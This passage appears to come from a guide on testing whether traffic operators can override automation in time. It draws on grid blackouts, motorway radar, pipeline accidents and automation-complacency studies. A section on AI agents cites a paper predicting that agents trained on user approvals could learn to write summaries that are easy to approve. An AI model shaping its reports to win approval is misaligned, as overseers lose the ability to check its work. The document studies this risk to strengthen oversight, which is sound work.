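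In 2004 the commission asked a panel of experts how much extra time would be enough. Their answers suggested a factor of two, so a crew that takes ten minutes in a demonstration should have twenty available. The commission was then considering a rule on such actions, but it later dropped the rule. It published the exercise as an illustration and said that plants need not always show a factor of two.

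If the demonstration fails, the plant can change the action, for instance by storing a tool beside the valve or sending two people instead of one. It can also show that more time is available than it had estimated. Otherwise it has to protect the equipment another way, such as with fire barriers and automatic sprinklers.

Operators can also save time by acting before a fault appears. The commission distinguishes *reactive* actions, which operators take after they see and diagnose a fault, from *preventive* ones, which they take without further diagnosis as soon as they know where the fire is. A traffic agency does something similar when it starts a relief plan at five o'clock every weekday without waiting for a queue to form.

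The comparison takes considerable work. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation under this guidance, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment operators would have to move and an estimate of how quickly smoke detectors would respond.

A related industry standard from the American Nuclear Society, ANSI/ANS-58.8, helps designers decide when they may count on an operator to act. The 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set minimum times that a design had to allow before its safety analysis could rely on an operator's action. If the design allowed less, designers had to automate the action or change the plant. These minimums were deliberately generous, and operators were expected to act faster in practice. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*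 (2019, reaffirmed in October 2024), covers how plants identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time limits on manual actions.

With the queue alarm and the prepared plan, the traffic override is feasible but not reliable by these standards. It takes 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the lane fills in four minutes. If stress doubles only the operator's own 50 seconds, the total rises to 4 minutes 10 seconds, which is too late. Doubling the whole time would give 6 minutes 40 seconds, but that is too harsh a test because the alarm and the signal cycle don't slow down under stress.

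The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers the available time short if it is tens of minutes or less, and warns that its method may not be able to justify complex actions in that time. Changing a signal plan is much simpler than lining up valves during a fire, and a full lane does far less damage than a failed reactor shutdown, so a city could reasonably accept a smaller margin. It should choose that margin before it runs the test.

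### Stopped cars on English motorways

England's smart motorways provide some of the best public measurements of these stages on roads. On the *all lane running* type, the hard shoulder has become an ordinary traffic lane, so a car that breaks down between emergency areas may have to stop in moving traffic. An operator who finds the car can close the lane by showing a red X on the overhead signs.

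Operators have no fixed deadline for responding to a stopped car, because another vehicle might hit it after ten seconds or not at all, but the risk of a collision grows with time. To estimate the benefits of radar, Tyler and colleagues therefore multiplied a casualty rate per minute by the number of minutes before drivers received a warning.

The AA's *17 minutes to spot a live lane breakdown on a smart motorway* (2019) publicised the 2016 evaluation's finding that, without radar, operators on a stretch of the M25 around London took an average of 17 minutes and 1 second to find a vehicle stopped in a live lane. More than a third of these breakdowns took over 15 minutes to find, and the longest took more than an hour. The operators' target was to set signs within three minutes of verifying an incident, so a driver could wait about twenty minutes for a red X even if they met it.

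These times come from only 33 incidents, but the delay makes sense. In heavy traffic, a stopped car soon causes a queue, and other detectors pick up the queue and lower the speed limits automatically. In light traffic, no queue forms, so nothing alerts the operator, even though other vehicles are moving fastest then.

Tyler and colleagues evaluated radar on a 13-kilometre section of the M25 over 57 days in the winter of 2015–16. The system alerted the operator less than a second after a vehicle had been still for 12 seconds. Operators took an average of 50 seconds to verify an event, and verified 90% within two minutes. Tyler and colleagues concluded that radar found stopped vehicles an average of 16 minutes sooner, although the comparison was with a different section of the motorway.

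Two other results make the improvement look less complete. The 50-second average covers only the 53.4% of alarms that operators responded to before the vehicle drove off and the alarm cleared itself. Radar also missed about 14% of stopped vehicles. If those still took 17 minutes to find and the rest took one, the overall average would be a little over three minutes. Few drivers would wait about that long, since most would be found in about a minute and the others would wait as long as before.

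The national system at first did worse than the trial. The Office of Rail and Road, the regulator that monitors National Highways, published its *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* in December 2022. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways, tested each site by comparing a day's alerts with camera footage. It changed the software after the poor results in 2022, and the regulator reported the new results in its *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* in December 2023.

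| Measure | Requirement | 2022 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to raise an alert | 20 s at most | 47.6 s | 12.2 s |
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 67.5% | 89% |
| False alerts | Under 15% | 74.8% | 6% |

The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because National Highways also changed how it calculated them. In 2023 it left out every alert that it could not fully verify from footage, often because the camera had been pointing the other way when the vehicle stopped. That removed 85% of alerts and left 564, of which only 112 concerned vehicles in live lanes. The software probably helped, since three pilot sites improved under both methods, but the size of the national improvement is less certain.

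Operators also took longer than planned to do their part. National Highways wanted them to classify 95% of alerts within 90 seconds, but between April and August 2022 they classified fewer than 70% that quickly. False alerts added to their work, and a fault known as mirroring could produce hundreds of alerts at once. At one control centre, operators said a new camera system was slow to turn and zoom.

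The Office of Rail and Road considered this delay less critical than the radar's because the system puts "report of obstruction" on the signs upstream without waiting for an operator. That reasoning applies to the warning but not to the red X, which still depends on a person. The automatic warning also needs a working sign, and the signs were available only 89.8% of the time in those five months.

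Performance has since held up reasonably well, though the evidence is thinner. Highways Magazine reported that the detection rate fell from 89% in 2023 to 86% in 2024, when roadworks cut the number of sites tested from 21 to 12. It also reported that a third of the tested systems missed the minimum. In March 2026 the Office of Rail and Road's *Safety improvements plateau on England’s Strategic Road Network* (2026) said that the technology still met the national requirements.

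The driver remains in danger until someone moves the vehicle. The Independent's *Target time for reaching drivers stranded on smart motorways* reported that traffic officers took an average of 9 minutes 49 seconds to arrive in September 2022, down from 17 minutes in 2020, on stretches where emergency areas are more than a mile apart. The 17 minutes it once took to find a stranded driver is a separate figure.

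National Highways says that its control centres can now set warning signs and close lanes "within minutes". That is plausible given the times for each stage, but checking it would require measuring the whole interval, from when a car stops to when the red X appears above its lane.

### Texas, February 2021

It is harder for operators to intervene in time on a power grid, because the grid can collapse in seconds. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. In Texas it should stay close to 60 hertz. If the frequency stays too low for too long, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse.

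Early on 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power stations across Texas while people needed electricity for heating. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, declared the first level of emergency shortly after midnight. At about 1:20 a.m. it began ordering local utilities to cut off customers, a measure called load shedding. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and of NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, investigated the event and reported in November 2021.

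Generators kept failing faster than the utilities shed load, and at about 1:51 the frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz. Protection systems at many power stations would disconnect them after nine minutes below that level. ERCOT ordered several more rounds of cuts, which brought the total to 10,500 megawatts by about two o'clock. The frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes 23 seconds, 4 minutes 37 seconds before those stations would have started to disconnect.

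The operators were quick because much of the work was already done. They had been watching the shortage develop for more than an hour, so they had little left to notice or diagnose. They had the authority to order cuts, and each utility knew its share. They still had to decide how much to cut, pass on the orders and wait for the utilities to open their circuit breakers.

There was also an automatic backstop, relays that would have started cutting off customers if the frequency had fallen to 59.3 hertz. The operators acted first, and the frequency bottomed out at 59.302 hertz, just above that threshold.

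The margin here is for preventing a collapse of the whole grid, which could have taken weeks to repair. The power cuts themselves did serious harm. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and at least 210 people died during the event. An override can prevent one harm in time and still cause or fail to prevent another, so an agency has to say which harm its margin refers to.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

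On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report in October 2025. According to the report, operators had about half an hour in which they could act before a final period of less than half a minute when they no longer could.

The first sign of trouble came at 12:03, when power and voltage began to swing back and forth for about five minutes. Wider swings followed from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France responded by reducing Spanish exports, reconnecting power lines and changing how the direct-current link between the two countries worked. These measures calmed the swings but also raised the voltage on the Spanish grid.

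The Spanish operator wanted another conventional power station in the south to help control the voltage, and took minutes to choose one. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, it made the choice at about 12:26, but the station could not be running before about 14:00, an hour and a half later.

At 12:32 the voltage started to rise again. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, along with a group of power stations. Nineteen seconds later, solar plants around Badajoz disconnected, followed within two seconds by wind and solar plants in several other provinces. Many of these plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:24 the system had collapsed, 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

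No operator could have diagnosed that sequence while it was happening. On the M25, operators needed an average of 50 seconds just to confirm that a car had stopped. Even from the rise in voltage at 12:32, operators had only 84 seconds, and they would have had to recognise that this rise was different from the earlier ones.

The automatic protection acted in time but did not save the grid. As the frequency fell, relays disconnected customers as designed, which helps when there is too little generation. But customers' demand also lowers the voltage, so disconnecting them raised it further when high voltage was already shutting down power stations.

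If people could have prevented the blackout, they would have had to act before 12:32:57. The Spanish inquiry found that the operator had scheduled too few conventional power stations able to control voltage that day, and had not replaced one that became unavailable the evening before. It also found that some scheduled stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. The operator rejects the first criticism and blames the power stations. Whichever account is right, people had hours to make useful decisions on the previous evening and some minutes at midday.

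### When no operator is fast enough

A process is too fast for human override if the time from its first clear sign to the harm is shorter than the time a typical crew needs to respond. The M25 figures suggest a rough threshold of two minutes, because one in ten verifications takes longer than that when operators have to look at a picture and decide what it means, even before anyone gives a command. A process that leaves less time should not depend on operators diagnosing the problem on the spot. In the last seconds in Spain, even an operator ready to press the right button would have been too late.

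Automatic trips handle the fastest cases. At a junction, the conflict monitor acts within about half a second, and load-shedding relays do a similar job for a grid. Trips act before anyone can diagnose the cause, so their designers have to foresee when a trip would make matters worse. The Spanish relays shed load, which was the right response to low frequency but the wrong one to high voltage.

False trips also cause problems. The motorway system sensibly displays mild warnings automatically but leaves lane closures to a person. Unnecessary warnings annoy drivers and, if frequent, lead them to ignore the signs, while an unnecessary lane closure forces fast traffic to merge.

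Setting limits in advance lets people decide while they still have time. A grid operator can schedule enough voltage control the day before. In April 2025, most Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, and in June 2025 the Spanish regulator approved rules that allow them to do so. If a detector starts the relief plan in the four-minute lane, the response no longer includes the operator's 50 seconds. It takes 2 minutes 30 seconds, and the margin grows from 40 seconds to a minute and a half. That would be enough even on the evening when the queue starts just as the light turns red.

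Slowing the process down gives the operator time to intervene again. If the signal upstream releases only 550 vehicles an hour into the lane instead of 700, the queue grows by two and a half vehicles a minute and takes eight minutes to fill the lane. Even the operator with no alarm, who needs seven minutes, would be in time. The other 150 vehicles an hour have to wait further back, so this works only where the road upstream has space for them.

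## Checking whether operators will notice that they must intervene

Noticing the problem is often the slowest stage of an intervention, as it was for stopped cars on the M25 when there was no radar to detect them. Operators can also miss a problem altogether and carry on with other work, whereas an operator who notices it but can't find the right command can still phone a colleague.

Operators can miss the need to intervene because the automation runs so smoothly that they stop watching it, or because it raises so many alarms that they cannot check them all.

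### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people make poor monitors of automated plants. She began with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and the designer's own mistakes stay in the system. The operator must then monitor the automation and take over when it isn't working, and automation makes both jobs harder.

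Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them, but somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators who have seen it work for months are unlikely to check it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing their values. Sharpe (2025) goes further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing from theory and earlier findings that nobody can sustain perfect attention.

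An alert operator may still be unable to judge what the automation is doing. The plant's owners installed the computer because it weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can. Nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make those decisions, it is a weak basis for checking them, and Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Traffic signals are slightly easier to monitor because an operator can see that a queue has reached the next junction, even without being able to tell whether RHODES should have ended a green two seconds earlier.

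Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose traffic on a side road grows a little every week, and adaptive software keeps giving that road a little more green. The queue looks normal until the green reaches its maximum, then suddenly starts to grow. Bainbridge wanted automation to watch for unusual movements in what it controls, and to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

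Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner and overcorrect. They then have trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own last action. People also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

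Operators also need to know what has happened in the last few minutes. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm about the side road has no such period, because the queue fills the road in twenty minutes.

Her remedies included alarms on the alarms, and main displays wired separately so that they would keep working if the computer failed. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. Elsewhere, she recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. She added that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

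*The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to her paper and criticises specialists who treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate. It argues that few of these specialists' own solutions would work without that variation. In a control room, an example might be an operator opening a camera feed that no procedure told them to open.

### Four gauges and a joystick

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how often people monitoring automation miss a failure, which Bainbridge, who drew on other people's studies, did not. Forty people took part in two experiments, with four 30-minute sessions at a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system faults.

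*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with the same design in more detail. It had 24 participants, aged 19 to 43. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and each fault shifted the pointer on one of four gauges. When the routine caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press a key.

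For one group, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%) for half the group and nine of every 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, the group with the changing routine and the group with the constant routine did not differ significantly. In all eleven later blocks, the changing group caught more of the faults that the routine missed. Its detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Later accounts of the 1993 paper usually give average detection rates of 82% for the changing group and 33% for the constant group. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

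This is the standard demonstration of automation complacency, poorer monitoring of an automated system by people who have come to rely on it. Both groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the constant group did not gain on those tasks by monitoring poorly. More surprisingly, people monitored the 87.5% routine no worse than the 56.25% one. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that people form an opinion of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine always behaves the same way.

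The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. In an earlier simulation of air traffic monitoring, detection also did not decline when a computer helped to spot conflicts between aircraft. Staff in a traffic management centre rarely watch only the signals, because they also deal with crashes, roadworks and phone calls, so the experiment with several tasks is closer to their work.

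The detection rates do not apply to traffic signals, because even the better routine missed two faults every ten minutes. An adaptive signal system may run for weeks without a serious failure, so its operators would have even less reason to check it.

### Experts, training and bad advice

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not overcome it.

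The review linked complacency to *automation bias*, in which people rely on a computer's advice instead of checking for themselves. They may overlook a problem because the computer didn't report it (an error of omission) or follow advice that is wrong (an error of commission). In a simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed nothing unusual. Two-person crews were also prone to these errors, so adding a second operator may not help much.

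An operator in a traffic management centre makes an error of omission if they fail to check a side road because no alarm has sounded. They make an error of commission if they send a technician to repair a detector because the software reported it faulty, when a crash has in fact blocked the road.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. Experiencing failures helped somewhat more. People who had seen a decision aid go wrong during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, although some still followed its bad advice. Operators who train only on correctly working software therefore miss useful experience.

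### Whether "complacent" is a fair description

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the term "complacency" in 2000, arguing that the fault may lie in the design of the system. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

An operator responsible for 196 junctions, as many as the Tees Valley system adjusts, would need almost 33 minutes to look at each one for ten seconds, even without a break. If a queue starts at a random moment and fills the road in twenty minutes, the road will be full before the operator's next look about 39% of the time. For a queue that takes four minutes, the figure is 88%. The operator could sensibly look less often at junctions that seldom go wrong, but failures there would then go unnoticed for longer.

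Complacency is also a poor explanation of an accident if the accident is the only evidence for it. *The danger of losing situation awareness* repeats the researcher John Flach's warning about this circular argument, in which operators lost track of the situation because they were complacent, and must have been complacent because they lost track of it.

Judging whether operators are complacent requires a standard for how often a sensible person would have checked the automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates one for a flight simulation with an automated task and applies it to earlier results. The best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency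 should have made their monitoring worse.

In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because a computer was handling the gauges, though they also asked participants to supervise the computer. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions.

However, obedience cannot explain the difference between the groups, because both received the same instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey also accepted that missed faults alone are weak evidence of complacency. They used the term only when people check less often than some reasonable standard and their performance suffers as a result. In some later experiments, researchers recorded which readings participants opened before accepting a computer's diagnosis, and found that participants often opened fewer than they needed to verify it.

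The objection is convincing for accident reports, because investigators seldom know how often the operator should have looked. But the experiments show that people can miss many failures in automation that behaves consistently. For a city, the choice of word mainly affects which remedy it tries. Telling the operator of 196 junctions to be more vigilant would not shorten the 33-minute round, whereas a queue alarm would make that round unnecessary.

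### What one operator can handle in ten minutes

Every alarm also takes some of the operator's time. In July 1994, two operators at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion. If they had split the alarms equally, each would have had a new one about every five seconds.

The usual limits now come from two documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, first published in 1999. ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation issued in 2009 and revised in 2016. Both were written for industrial plants such as refineries, so a traffic agency can use the limits but doesn't have to meet them.

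Under ISA-18.2, an alarm alerts the operator to an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. Messages that need no response belong in a log, and moving them there is often the easiest way to reduce the number of alarms.

The limits are so low because each alarm takes time to handle. If an operator with no other duties needs 50 seconds to verify an alarm, as on the M25, and 40 seconds to decide what to do and send a command, each alarm takes 90 seconds and the operator can finish six in ten minutes. The last column of the table uses this assumption, and the judgements come from the two documents.

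| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Judgement | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very likely acceptable (both) | 15% |
| 2 | Manageable (EEMUA 191); the most an operator can manage on average (ISA-18.2) | 30% |
| 5 | Probably too demanding (EEMUA 191) | 75% |
| More than 10 | Very likely unacceptable (EEMUA 191); an alarm flood (ISA-18.2) | Over 150% |

If ten alarms arrive at one-minute intervals, the operator opens the tenth four and a half minutes after it sounds. A lane that fills in four minutes would already be full by then, even though the operator handled every alarm correctly and never took a break.

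An average alarm rate can hide this problem. Six alarms an hour is an acceptable rate, but if a storm sets off all six at once, the operator won't get to the last one for seven and a half minutes. ISA-18.2 therefore counts floods separately. A flood starts when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time, or about 100 minutes a week.

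Traffic signals are prone to alarm floods because neighbouring junctions share power supplies and data links. A power cut at thirty junctions can raise thirty alarms just as a crash elsewhere starts a queue. Software that combines the thirty into one alarm for the district would leave the operator time to notice the queue.

False alarms, like those from the English motorway radar, use up the same time and can also teach operators to expect nothing.

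### Ohio, 2003: the alarms stopped

Alarms can also fail without anyone noticing, as Bainbridge warned. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, an electricity company that ran part of Ohio's grid from a control room in Akron. A joint US-Canadian government task force investigated the blackout that followed and reported in April 2004.

The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. Measurements kept reaching the control room in Akron, but the software no longer turned them into alarms, and the operators got no warning that it had stopped. They kept working as if the silence meant that nothing was wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected, and the operators received no alarm for any of them.

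Other people could see that something was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had disconnected and reconnected, but the Akron operators had no alarm or log entry for it. More calls followed over the next hour. At 14:41 the main server for the alarms failed and automatically paged the computer support staff. The staff later restarted it but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

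Many control rooms have a large wall map that shows which lines are in service. The Akron control room had none, so operators could see that a line had failed only by opening the right screen, which they had no reason to do.

Just before 16:06 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, affecting about 50 million people. The task force found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed could have prevented the spread. The operators had about an hour to use this possible override after the first of the three lines failed, but they did not recognise the emergency in time.

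A regular test signal would have exposed the 2003 alarm failure early. In this setup, the alarm software sends a message every minute to a separate device, which sounds a buzzer if the messages stop. The buzzer has to sound in the control room, because the page sent in 2003 reached only the support staff.

### Michigan, 2010: the alarms had an innocent explanation

Operators misread working alarms when an oil pipeline burst in Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010. The pipeline, Line 6B, ruptured at 17:58 during a planned shutdown. The Canadian company Enbridge ran it from a control room in Edmonton, about 2,500 kilometres away. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2012 that Enbridge took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture.

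Alarms showed low pressure and an imbalance between the oil entering the pipe and the oil leaving it. A leak causes both, but so can an ordinary shutdown. When the flow stops, the liquid can separate and leave a pocket of vapour, which lowers the pressure and distorts the leak calculation. The control room staff and the specialist who helped them interpret leak alarms concluded that vapour had caused the alarms.

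The next morning they restarted the pipeline twice, pumping for about an hour and a half in total to fill the supposed gap. The safety board estimated that the pipeline released more than 840,000 US gallons (3.2 million litres) of oil and attributed 81% of it to those two restarts. Enbridge required operators to shut down the pipeline if they could not resolve such readings within ten minutes, but they exceeded that limit.

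Residents had called emergency services about a smell on the first evening, but nobody passed their reports on to Edmonton. The company learned of the spill at 11:17 the next morning, when an employee of a local gas utility phoned.

The staff needed evidence that would differ between a vapour pocket and a leak. More alarms of the same kind would not have helped, because the staff already had an explanation for them. Pumping oil fills a vapour pocket, so pressure should recover after a predictable volume. If the staff had set that volume as a limit before the first restart, low pressure beyond it would have counted against their theory. A traffic operator who blames an odd reading on a broken detector can do a similar check by looking at the road through a camera.

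### Washington, 2009: the alarms were routine

On 22 June 2009 a Metro train in Washington, DC ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station and killed nine people, including its operator. The electrical circuit that detected trains on that section of track failed to detect the stopped train, so the automatic control system treated the track as clear and commanded the train behind to travel at 55 miles an hour.

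The safety board's investigation, published in 2010, found that the circuit had been faulty since maintenance work five days earlier. Trains had disappeared from the system as they crossed it, but they usually kept moving and reappeared on the next circuit. The control centre's software produced alarms for faulty circuits, but there were so many across the network, nearly all without consequence, that controllers had become used to clearing them.

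The operator of the second train applied the emergency brake, but by the time she could see what was ahead, she had too little time left to stop. At 55 miles an hour, a train covers about 25 metres a second. If it slows by 1.3 metres per second every second, a plausible rate for emergency braking, it needs about 19 seconds and 230 metres to stop.

Metro had earlier chances to prevent the collision without anyone having to react quickly. After two near-collisions close to Rosslyn station in 2005, its engineers developed a better test for track circuits that fail to detect trains. The safety board blamed the collision partly on Metro's failure to use the test routinely across its network.

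Staff who clear the same alarm thousands of times without harm learn that it is safe to clear. An agency can check its log for this by listing the types of alarm that almost never lead to action. Some will be useless and can be removed. Others may indicate a real hazard that has not yet hurt anyone, and for those the agency has to repair the equipment or let the alarm stop traffic automatically.

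### AI agents and air traffic control

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little direction. These programs often ask users to approve an action before continuing. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the work of oversight weakens the abilities people need to do it.

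They argue this from earlier research and ran no experiment of their own. Some of the studies they cite took measurements, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Other evidence is self-reported, with programmers describing their boredom and experienced developers describing shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. None of this shows how often a signal operator would miss a fault.

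Mitchell and colleagues also predict a possible feedback loop in which careless approvals may teach an agent to produce summaries that are easy to approve, if developers train it on its users' approvals. This could happen with a language model that recommends timing plans and learns from which ones operators accept, but it would not happen with a signal controller that learns only from traffic measurements.

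The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that following a plan as it unfolds is more demanding than judging results. Adaptive traffic signals fall in between because they act on their own but repeat a few familiar actions.

For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two British air traffic operations rooms and interviewed controllers, who use software that warns of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers had learned, from experience and from each other, the unusual situations in which they needed to check the software. They also understood how it worked, compared it with their other tools, and were trained never to rely on tools alone.

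This is encouraging evidence that a workforce can stay sceptical of tools it uses every day. However, Procter and Rouncefield did not measure how often controllers caught an error, so their account cannot be compared with the detection rates from the flight simulation. Their controllers were also directing the aircraft themselves. It is still unclear whether the same habits would survive if controllers only supervised an AI agent, and the paper's advice on keeping them in practice has not yet been tested in that setting.

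A traffic agency could easily copy the shared knowledge of unusual situations by having its operators keep a list of conditions in which the adaptive software is known to detect traffic incorrectly, such as low sun shining into a camera or roadworks that move a lane away from its detector. If the controller is learned, they would need to review the list after each retraining.

### Counting alarms, planting faults and comparing measurements

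An assessor can start with thirty days of the alarm log and count the alarms per operator in each ten-minute period, since an average can hide surges. Two thousand alarms in thirty days is fewer than three an hour, but half of them may have arrived on two stormy evenings. The assessor should also find the ten most frequent types of alarm and see what operators did about each one.

An alarm log with few entries also needs checking, because the alarm software may have stopped working, as it did in Akron at 14:14. The assessor can stop the alarm software on a test system, or on the live system while a colleague monitors it, and time how long the operators take to notice. If they find out only when somebody tells them, the agency needs a separate device to detect alarm failures.

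An assessor can test operators' attention more directly by planting faults. Mitchell and colleagues propose putting known errors into an AI agent's output to see whether its overseer catches them. In a traffic management centre, the assessor could replay a recorded queue on one junction's display or freeze one detector's reading while a second person watches the real junction. The test should not affect the traffic lights.

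Participants in the flight simulation monitored well when they had no other task, so testing idle operators will overstate how well operators notice faults. Testers should introduce the fault without warning, well into a shift, while the operator is busy with something else.

Ten planted faults are too few to show that operators catch nearly everything. A team that detects 74% of faults would catch all ten about one time in twenty. To rule out a detection rate below 95% with the same confidence, a team would have to catch 59 in a row. Few agencies will plant that many in one exercise, but they could spread them over a year or two.

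Planted faults can do harm if managers use them carelessly. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the rate of computer failures would make operators distrust the system. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure instead of to do the job well. They suggest responding to a missed fault with a break, a change of task or retraining. If several operators miss the same fault, the display is probably the cause.

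Finally, the assessor should trace where the information on the operator's screen comes from. If the adaptive software and the screen both use the side road's detector, a broken detector will mislead the software and the operator in the same way. The agency needs at least one measurement that does not pass through the automation, such as position reports from city buses or travel times from drivers' phones. If buses need eight minutes to cover a stretch of the side road that the screen shows as clear, a simple comparison can raise an alarm. This works equally well with a learned controller, because nobody has to understand how the controller chose its timings.

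## Checking that operators can reach the control and are free to use it

An operator who has noticed the queue on the side road and found its cause may still be unable to relieve it, because the control is out of reach or someone else has to approve its use. Some controls take more strength than a person has, and others adjust only one junction at a time when twenty need adjusting. An operator may also choose not to act, because managers are more likely to ask about a mistaken override than about a queue.

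Traffic agencies seldom publish minute-by-minute accounts of such delays. Accident investigators have published them for gas pipelines and aircraft, and their timelines show how long people took to act on a problem once they knew about it.

### San Bruno, 2010

At 6:11 p.m. on 9 September 2010, a gas transmission pipeline burst in a residential area of San Bruno, California, and the gas caught fire. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. To stop the gas, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) had to close two valves by hand, one on each side of the break, about 2.4 kilometres apart.

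The times below come from *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent to the company a year later.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:11 | The pipeline bursts |
| 6:18 | One control room operator knows by now that Line 132 has broken, according to his later interview |
| 6:23 | The dispatch centre sends one service representative to look at the scene |
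| 6:35 | Two mechanics report to a company yard on their own initiative |
| 6:55 | The same operator tells the dispatch centre that Line 132 is feeding the fire |
| 7:06 | The mechanics set out for the valves without orders |
| 7:29 | The control room closes remote valves at Martin Station |
| 7:30 | The mechanics close the valve south of the break |
| 7:46 | They close the valve north of it |

The response took 95 minutes. Nobody set out for the first 55, and driving to the valves and closing them took the other 40. The mechanics spent 31 minutes at the yard, and the NTSB noted that they would have lost more time if they had waited for official orders.

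Nobody in the control room was in charge of the response. Whoever was free answered the phone, and staff spent much of the first 90 minutes briefing colleagues and officials. Several operators contacted the same supervisor without realising that a colleague had already reached him. At 6:51 one operator still doubted that the broken pipe was a transmission line, more than half an hour after another had concluded that it was.

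The control room could have closed the valves at Martin Station remotely and reduced the flow much sooner. At 7:25 a supervisor asked whether the control room would close them. The operator preferred to have mechanics close the line valves by hand, because that would cut off fewer customers. Two minutes later a supervisor at the scene asked for the remote valves to be closed, and the same operator closed them.

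A manager at PG&E later acknowledged that remote controls on the two valves beside the break could have saved about an hour. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to the federal pipeline regulator repeats this estimate, but the saving depends on someone deciding to use the controls. The remote valves at Martin Station stayed open for 78 minutes after the break. Automatic valves would not have needed an operator's decision, and the pressure at Martin Station fell fast enough to have triggered such a valve.

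PG&E had considered such valves in 2006 and decided against them. It argued in an internal memorandum that a rupture does most of its damage in the first 30 seconds, so faster closure would make little difference to safety. No operator could have prevented the first explosion, but PG&E's reasoning did not account for the later harm. The NTSB found that the burning gas spread the fire to more houses and kept firefighters out of the area. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) recommended that the company put one person in command of such emergencies, give everyone else specific duties and practise the procedure in drills.

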